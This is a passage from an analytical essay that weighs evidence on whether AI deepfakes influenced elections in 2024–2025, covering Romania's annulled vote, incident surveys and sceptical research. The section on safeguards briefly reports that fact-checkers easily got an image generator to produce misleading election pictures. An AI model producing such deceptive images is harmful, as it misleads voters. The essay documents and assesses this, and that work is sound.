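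Their evidence on persuasion comes mainly from campaign research that predates generative AI. A 2017 analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, zero effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In a later experiment, about 1.7 million voters considered persuadable received an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, and the campaign had only small effects on turnout. Another team removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates. If professionals with billions of dollars achieve so little, people making deepfakes with far fewer resources should not expect to do better.

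That is a strong argument against large effects, but viewers know that an advertisement is meant to win their vote, whereas a fake recording is presented as evidence. The zero estimate also applies to general elections, where party loyalty decides most votes. The Biden robocall came in a primary, where all the candidates belong to the same party, and was aimed at turnout, the one outcome on which the large advertising experiment found an effect.

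Simon and Altay's argument about reach relies on a 2024 review of behavioural research, which found that exposure to false and inflammatory content online is low and "concentrated among a narrow fringe" who are strongly motivated to look for it. Many undecided voters probably fall outside that fringe, though the finding isn't direct evidence about them. AI fakes also seem to have been a small part of what circulated in 2024. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms.

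Such counts leave out private messages, a gap that a study in India partly fills. The researchers analysed two million WhatsApp messages and found 1,858 that had gone viral, of which fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. That figure would not include any fakes that circulated in a few family groups without going viral.

Simon and Altay's argument about demand explains why cheap fakes do so well. People who want a falsehood can already find one, and they judge it by whether it fits their beliefs and who passes it on. People with unfavourable views of vaccines, for example, are much more likely to visit websites that share those views. A more realistic picture adds little for such an audience, and more copies of it compete for the same limited attention. Extra supply would matter only if some demand were unmet.

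The weakness in this argument is that demand for a story differs from demand for proof of it. Plenty of Slovaks may have been ready to believe in 2023 that a liberal politician would rig a vote, but they had no recording of him discussing it until someone faked one. Simon and Altay would answer that distrust and pro-Russian feeling explain both the election result and the clip's popularity. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the clip had no effect of its own. They also concede that AI could lead propagandists to replace some crude fakes with polished ones, and leave open whether the polished ones would persuade more people.

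Simon and Altay add that if AI had swayed large numbers of voters, the effect would have shown up in polling discrepancies or unusual turnout. They conclude that current evidence "rules out strong, measurable effects" but not subtler ones. They are right that a mass swing would have been visible, but a shift of half a percentage point would be indistinguishable from ordinary polling error.

AI fakes may have had subtler effects than changing votes. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, told NPR that he thought they had affected people's thinking but not the outcome of the US election. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) cites research that similarly found deepfakes more likely to erode trust in elections and the media than to change a candidate's favourability. Politicians also used the existence of AI as an excuse to deny real events. In August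 2024 Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to fake a crowd at her rally, although thousands of people had been there. Simon and Altay accept that this danger is real but doubt that AI adds much to ordinary lying. They cite a small German experiment in which seeing a deepfake made people trust all types of media less, even after they learned it was fake. Nobody has shown that this effect lasts.

### Deepfakes and the campaign calendar

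In the peer-reviewed *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues (2026) examined when deepfakes appeared during the US presidential race. They gathered 414 items from an academic database of political deepfakes, from fact-checkers and similar monitoring groups, and from Google alerts for the word "deepfake". They dropped 106 from outside May to December 2024, 59 that were no longer online, and 18 from ordinary websites or from platforms with very few examples. The remaining 231 were 169 images, 38 videos and 24 audio clips.

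The team compared the dates of the deepfakes with 21 campaign events, from Trump's criminal conviction in May to election day. Deepfakes clustered around events. Of the days within a week of any deepfake, 70 percent were also within a week of an event, compared with 21 percent of other days. Deepfake activity correlated most strongly with events four days later, at r = 0.21. Squared, that correlation accounts for roughly 4 percent of the daily variation. The researchers call the relationship "generally not very strong".

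It also depends heavily on one week. Six days between 14 and 20 August account for 149 of the 231 deepfakes, including 50 on 18 August, while at least half the days in the study had no new ones. Those six days were the only statistically significant spikes in eight months. Postiglione and colleagues link them to the Democratic convention and suggest that people were making deepfakes in anticipation of it. They date the convention from 21 August, but it opened on 19 August, so two of the six days fell during it.

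The timing of the deepfakes is better evidence for the sceptics. The team found no surge before the presidential debates, and in the week before election day it recorded no deepfakes aimed at just one party. Farid had called a bombshell fake at that point the "nightmare situation". Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who helped build the academic database, told Tuquero that there had been no "massive eleventh hour campaign" misleading people about where to vote.

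Some AI content clearly reached a mass audience, not just a fringe. Deepfakes posted on 21 July, the day Biden withdrew, drew an average of 79.9 million views. The researchers did not separate jokes from deceptions in their tests, so this figure is a poor measure of how many people were fooled.

Postiglione and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed fakes in private networks and fakes that no fact-checker had flagged. The WIRED database and the News Literacy Project's dashboard have the same gap, so the agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it seems. Zeve Sanderson of New York University told NPR that researchers still lacked a rigorous sense of who had used generative AI at scale, how, and for what. The collections establish that few deceptive deepfakes became notorious, but not how many circulated unnoticed, although a fake that nobody notices is unlikely to have swayed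 a national electorate.

### Did the safeguards work?

Schiff, by contrast, believes that attention from campaigners, officials, researchers and the public "did matter" in keeping the year quiet, and that deepfake detection, awareness campaigns and outright bans all helped. On this view, the warnings led people to prevent the deception. Meta and OpenAI said their tools had refused hundreds of thousands of requests for images of the American candidates. In India, an AI artist who works under the name Sahid SK told NPR that fear of legal notices was the only reason there had not been more deepfakes. Even Simon and Altay allow that exaggerated concern may have contributed to the good result.

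The safeguards were far from complete. Tuquero reported that PolitiFact had easily got Meta's image generator to produce pictures that could have supported the story about immigrants eating pets. The count of refusals doesn't show how many of the people refused wanted to deceive anyone, or how many went to another tool. Company rules on AI also couldn't prevent staged videos or misleading captions. Microsoft observed in August 2024 that many of the foreign groups it tracked had gone back to simple edits and false logos because those had worked before. The groups seem to have preferred these methods rather than been forced into them, though restrictions on AI tools could also have pushed them that way.

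Safeguards probably did reduce the number of AI fakes, especially casual ones made with mainstream tools, but they don't explain well why deceivers found cheap fakes good enough. Every major election in 2024 had some safeguards, so no comparison can show how much harm they prevented. If low demand was what limited AI fakes, weaker safeguards would change little in later elections, but if the safeguards were holding deceivers back, removing them could do serious harm.

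### Close and local races

A small average effect can still decide a close election. One expert Jackson and Conroy interviewed for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that "a stadium full of people" would decide the US presidency. To change the result, a forger would need to reach the right voters in the right state, perhaps in a minority language that fewer fact-checkers monitor. None of the evidence from 2024 shows that anyone managed this, but it would not show up in the national averages.

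Local elections are probably more vulnerable to AI deception than national ones. Many of Jackson and Conroy's experts doubted that a fake of a presidential candidate would last long, because national reporters would expose it quickly. But local newspapers have been closing for years, and a candidate for county office may have no reporter to contact about a fake. Simon and Altay also concede that AI content could have a stronger impact where few other messages circulate. Their best evidence comes from national contests, where voters had already heard a lot about the candidates.

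## Myers's 2025 judgment that AI had begun to affect results

In *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy*, published in June 2025, Myers and Stuart A. Thompson looked back at the same wave of elections and reached a darker conclusion than the sceptics. They reported that, according to officials and experts, AI had for the first time "begun to have an impact on election results". Three paragraphs later they went further, writing without attribution that Romania's presidential election, which a court had annulled, was the first major one "in which A.I. played a decisive role in the outcome".

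Newspapers abroad reprinted the article in different versions. The Oman Observer's *AI is starting to wear down democracy* (2025) cut the words "for the first time" from the opening sentence and dropped much of the second half, while the Irish Times' *‘Really scary territory’* (2025) kept both.

### Attributed and unattributed claims

Myers and Thompson asserted, without citing a source, that AI had amplified social and partisan divisions and strengthened anti-government feeling, especially on the far right, which had surged in Germany, Poland and Portugal. Far-right parties were gaining in Europe long before anyone could make a fake video from a text prompt, so the surge is weak evidence of AI's influence.

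Their German example has a similar gap. OpenAI had disclosed that a Russian operation used ChatGPT during the February 2025 election, and that one of the operation's accounts on X gained 27,000 followers while promoting the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD). Myers and Thompson then noted that the AfD had doubled its seats. They did not say that the operation caused the gain, but the order of the sentences suggests it, and an account with 27,000 followers could hardly explain a national result.

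The experts they quoted mostly described what the technology could do. Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, said propagandists used to have to choose between the quality of human troll farms and the scale of bots, but could now have both. The study of DC Weekly, the oldest site in Dougan's network, supports her claim for text. Saman Nazari of Alliance 4 Europe made the stronger claim that the German and Polish elections of 2025 had shown for the first time how effective AI was for foreign campaigns and domestic parties. The article's Polish evidence was a set of fake Russian videos suggesting that Ukrainian refugees were planning attacks to disrupt the vote, but it did not indicate how many Poles believed them.

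The article cites researchers at the University of Notre Dame who found that fake accounts generated with AI tools could easily evade detection on eight large platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and X. This complicates the argument of two sceptics, Kapoor and Narayanan, that AI leaves the cost of distribution unchanged. If AI can run accounts that platforms fail to remove, that cost falls somewhat, though those accounts still have to find an audience.

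### The survey of 215 incidents

For worldwide data, Myers and Thompson relied on the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), an independent scientific organisation based in Switzerland. IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) covers all 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024 and lists 215 incidents involving generative AI. Ninety percent involved making content, such as images, videos, audio messages or social media posts.

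The article reported that AI "was used in more than 80 percent" of the elections. IPIE's figure is 80 percent of the countries, or 40 out of 50. The difference is small. More importantly, a single known incident puts a country among the 40, so a country with one obscure fake counts the same as one with a campaign full of them. The 40 countries averaged between five and six incidents each over a whole election year.

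Myers and Thompson also used IPIE's 25 percent figure misleadingly. They introduced it by remarking that not all uses were nefarious, and explained that candidates had used AI for themselves, to translate speeches or identify blocs of voters. But the figure is the share of incidents in IPIE's data that candidates and parties produced, which would include a party's fake recording of its opponent. Sebastian Valenzuela, IPIE's chief science officer, said only that parties and candidates "sometimes" aimed to inform and engage voters.

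Foreign actors produced 20 percent of the incidents and other known sources 9 percent, while nobody has identified the source of the remaining 46 percent. Among incidents with a known source, domestic candidates and parties were responsible for more than foreign actors. Myers and Thompson, however, wrote in their article that the "most intensive" deceptive uses came from autocratic states such as Russia, China and Iran. IPIE's count does not establish this, though it could still be true, since one foreign operation may produce thousands of items.

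The article was careful to say that AI "was characterised as" harmful in 69 percent of incidents. A press release from IPIE (2025) similarly said the incidents "were portrayed as" having a harmful role, and explained that the researchers built the database from media reports around the world and that a scientific panel vetted it. The 69 percent therefore depends heavily on how reporters described each case, and reporters are much more likely to write about a faked confession than about a candidate who used AI to translate a leaflet. Campaigns also have little reason to reveal that they use AI, as the German Council on Foreign Relations (DGAP) found when it gathered incidents from six countries for its *AI Democracy Initiative*. Harmless uses are probably under-represented, but so are deceptions that nobody noticed.

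Kapoor and Narayanan judged what each maker had intended and found no deceptive intent in half of their 78 cases. IPIE recorded the role that AI reportedly played, so the two findings may not conflict. A chatbot error that gives voters the wrong polling date could count as harmless in Kapoor and Narayanan's database and harmful in IPIE's.

Neither database measures an effect on votes, because incident counts don't show who saw a fake or how those people voted compared with similar people who hadn't seen it. IPIE acknowledged in its release that it "remains difficult to measure the specific impact" of AI on particular elections. Inga Kristina Trauthig, who led the survey, nonetheless told the Times that harmful misuse had "largely eclipsed" AI's potential benefits in 2024. *Generative Propaganda*, by Madeleine Daepp and colleagues (2025), refers readers to Trauthig's team's review of the year's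 incidents but describes deceptive use in 2024 as limited compared with what researchers had expected. It allows for a few exceptions in which observers thought a fraudulent deepfake had made a difference. The paper is separate from the study of DC Weekly with the same main title.

The lack of data also limits what sceptics can conclude. Babwah Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025), in *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*, agree that AI did not have the catastrophic effect on the US vote that many had predicted. But they say gaps in research and poor disclosure in political advertising make it hard to say anything more definite.

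### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024 with 22.94 percent of the vote. Polls at the start of the month had put him below 1 percent. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified intelligence notes, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the court annulled the whole election.

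In the Constitutional Court of Romania's *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024), or Ruling 32, the nine judges unanimously found that the intelligence notes pointed mainly to undeclared campaign money and to the manipulation of voters and unequal treatment of candidates through the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence". But the judges identified no deepfake, cloned voice or other AI-made item. They specifically found that one candidate had benefited from aggressive promotion that exploited platforms' algorithms, that his material lacked the markings required by election law, and that he had declared a campaign budget of zero.

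"Artificial intelligence" may also have a broader meaning in the ruling than in the article. European legal bodies use the term broadly enough to include TikTok's recommendation system, which selects what each user sees next. Myers and Thompson opened with "the explosion of generative artificial intelligence", which is a different technology. A recommendation system promotes a video in the same way whether a person or a machine made it.

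The Romanian Intelligence Service's declassified *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024) attributes Georgescu's rise to a coordinated TikTok campaign that intensified in the last two weeks. It began with a network of 25,000 accounts, 797 of them several years old and almost inactive until 11 November. Each account had its own IP address, whereas bots typically share infrastructure. Organisers on the messaging service Telegram gave supporters hashtags, emoji and finished videos, and taught them to screen-record and alter clips so that TikTok would treat the clips as original. TikTok told the authorities that many accounts using one campaign hashtag belonged to real people who were posting voluntarily.

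The campaign also included paid promotion. TikTok confirmed that Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian with a background in cryptocurrency companies, had paid $381,000 in a month to users who promoted Georgescu. A South African company offered influencers €1,000 to distribute a video. Some of the influencers deliberately did not label their posts as advertising.

According to the note, TikTok's systems classed posts from the network as entertainment and showed them without restriction, while heavily filtering posts by rival candidates. Some unmarked material stayed visible in Romania on election day, even after officials had asked TikTok to remove it.

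That note doesn't mention AI-made text, images, audio or video. Organisers could have done everything it describes with human labour, ordinary editing and money, though they may also have used AI to write posts or comments. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that prosecutors have accused Peșchir of helping to finance a campaign in which more than 20,000 TikTok accounts produced over 2.1 million comments for Georgescu. AI would be useful for writing that many comments, but simple copying would also work.

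The files strongly suggested Russian interference but did not directly state it, according to a Politico analysis cited in the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia’s Digital Trace in Romania’s Political Crisis*. One document suggested a state actor, and the agency thought a skilled marketing firm had probably run the campaign. Myers and Thompson first attributed the claim of a Russian operation to government officials, but later in the article stated it as fact.

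Romanian prosecutors supported both parts of the story three months after the article appeared. On 16 September 2025 Alex Florența, the prosecutor general, said that Georgescu had benefited from a Russian hybrid war of cyberattacks, disinformation and aggressive online promotion. Much of that promotion was AI-generated, according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. Radio Romania International's *Romania and the hybrid war* (2025) reported that his office had found campaigns with clear links to Russia. If Florența is right, AI was a substantial part of the operation, and the article was correct that Russia had used it. That would not show that voters chose Georgescu because of the AI-made material, or that human-made posts would have worked less well with the same accounts and money.

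### An annulled vote and changed votes

European standards do not require proof that the result changed before a court annuls an election. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, examined the question in January 2025 without ruling on the facts in Romania. Its *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) sets the test as whether irregularities "may have affected the outcome" and describes requiring proof that they did as "too high a hurdle".

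The commission lists Romania among the countries that appear to apply a stricter test, under which an effect on the result must be more likely than not. The Constitutional Court asserted that the campaign had distorted the will of the voters, but Ruling 32 contains no estimate of how many votes changed and no method for producing one. The intelligence service likewise asserted that the TikTok campaign had secured Georgescu's first place. Its evidence was that his poll numbers rose as the network became active. This timing makes an effect plausible, but it does not show whether the campaign persuaded people or only informed those who already disliked the main parties that Georgescu was standing.

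The commission said that judges should set out the violations and evidence precisely and must not rely solely on classified intelligence. It also found it "hard to see" how the form and content of candidates' messages could justify annulling an election under current European case law. Hidden funding and unmarked advertising are firmer legal grounds, and neither depends on AI.

Georgescu challenged the annulment at the European Court of Human Rights. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the judges declared the case inadmissible, mainly because the treaty right to free elections covers legislatures and Romania's presidency is not one. They summarised the Romanian court's finding on AI but did not assess it.

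"Decisive" might be defensible in a narrower sense, because the 2024 election ended in an annulment and the judges cited AI when they annulled it. But they also cited the funding and labelling violations, and never said that AI alone would have been enough. JD Vance, the American vice-president, criticised the annulment by mocking the idea that a few hundred thousand dollars of foreign digital advertising could destroy a democracy. Advertising is closer to what the declassified note describes.

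The article's specific examples of AI-made content in Romania come from the rerun in May 2025. Georgescu, then under criminal investigation, could not stand, and George Simion replaced him as the nationalist candidate. A fake video made Trump appear to criticise Romania's leaders, according to researchers at the Bulgarian-Romanian Observatory of Digital Media. TikTok said it had removed more than 7,300 posts in the two weeks before the second round, including undisclosed AI content. Nicușor Dan, the centrist mayor of Bucharest, won, so the nationalist lost the Romanian vote in which AI fakes were better documented. Dan's victory does not prove that the fakes had no effect, because voters had been warned by then and TikTok was under pressure from a European Union investigation.

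The public evidence supports a weaker claim than Myers and Thompson's. A covert campaign probably helped Georgescu, Russia was probably involved, and AI probably produced some of the material. How much AI added to the accounts, payments and recommendations is unknown.

### Trust in elections

Myers and Thompson attributed their second main claim, that AI is undermining faith in elections, to officials and experts. Lucas Hansen, a founder of the non-profit CivAI, which studies AI's dangers, told them that AI was muddling public debate so badly that people were becoming disillusioned, and that he was not sure there was "much of a way back".

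In a Carnegie Endowment (2026) survey of Californians in the summer of 2025, 57 percent were "very concerned" about the influence of deepfakes and other AI-generated content on elections, and only 8 percent were "very confident" that they could tell real content from fake online. But people can worry about deepfakes and still trust election results, and a single survey cannot show that trust has fallen. Some of the concern may come from news coverage of deepfakes, including articles like this one, rather than from deepfakes themselves.

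AI can damage trust without anyone making a fake. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". Politicians usually do this to escape blame. The Atlantic Council (2024) pointed out that Trump's false claim about Harris's crowd was unusual because he was denying evidence of an opponent's popularity.

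That lie was easy to disprove because a rally has plenty of witnesses. It would be much harder to prove that a recording of a private conversation was genuine. The person recorded could deny it, and there might be no other witness. Detection software could not reliably settle the matter, since some tools wrongly rated the fake Nuland recording as probably authentic. This difficulty is a stronger reason for concern than the survey figures, though it does not show that politicians have yet gained many votes by calling real recordings fake.

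Romania's case suggests that the response to election interference can also damage trust. The Constitutional Court said annulling the election would help restore citizens' confidence in the authorities, but in September 2025 Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025) reported that the annulment had gravely damaged Romanians' trust in the democratic process. If so, much of the harm came from the response, and would have followed whether or not the videos were AI-made.

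### The 2026 midterms

By the American midterms of November 2026, AI tools had improved considerably and campaigns had begun to use them routinely. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of AI-made advertisements clearly shows that campaigns adopted the tools. But like IPIE's survey, the count does not measure how many voters saw each advertisement or changed their minds.

By 2026 researchers had better evidence that AI could persuade people under controlled conditions. Adam Berinsky, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said his team found that conversations with AI shifted participants' attitudes more than traditional advertisements did. He called this new in MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*, but added that going from the laboratory to deciding an election "still has to clear the delivery problem — and nobody has".

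Participants in an experiment have agreed to talk to an AI, unlike the Ohio voters who hung up on Matthew Diemer's AI caller. If a campaign could get voters to talk to an AI, the advertising studies Simon and Altay rely on could be a poor guide to what AI can do, because those studies measured the effects of one-way messages.
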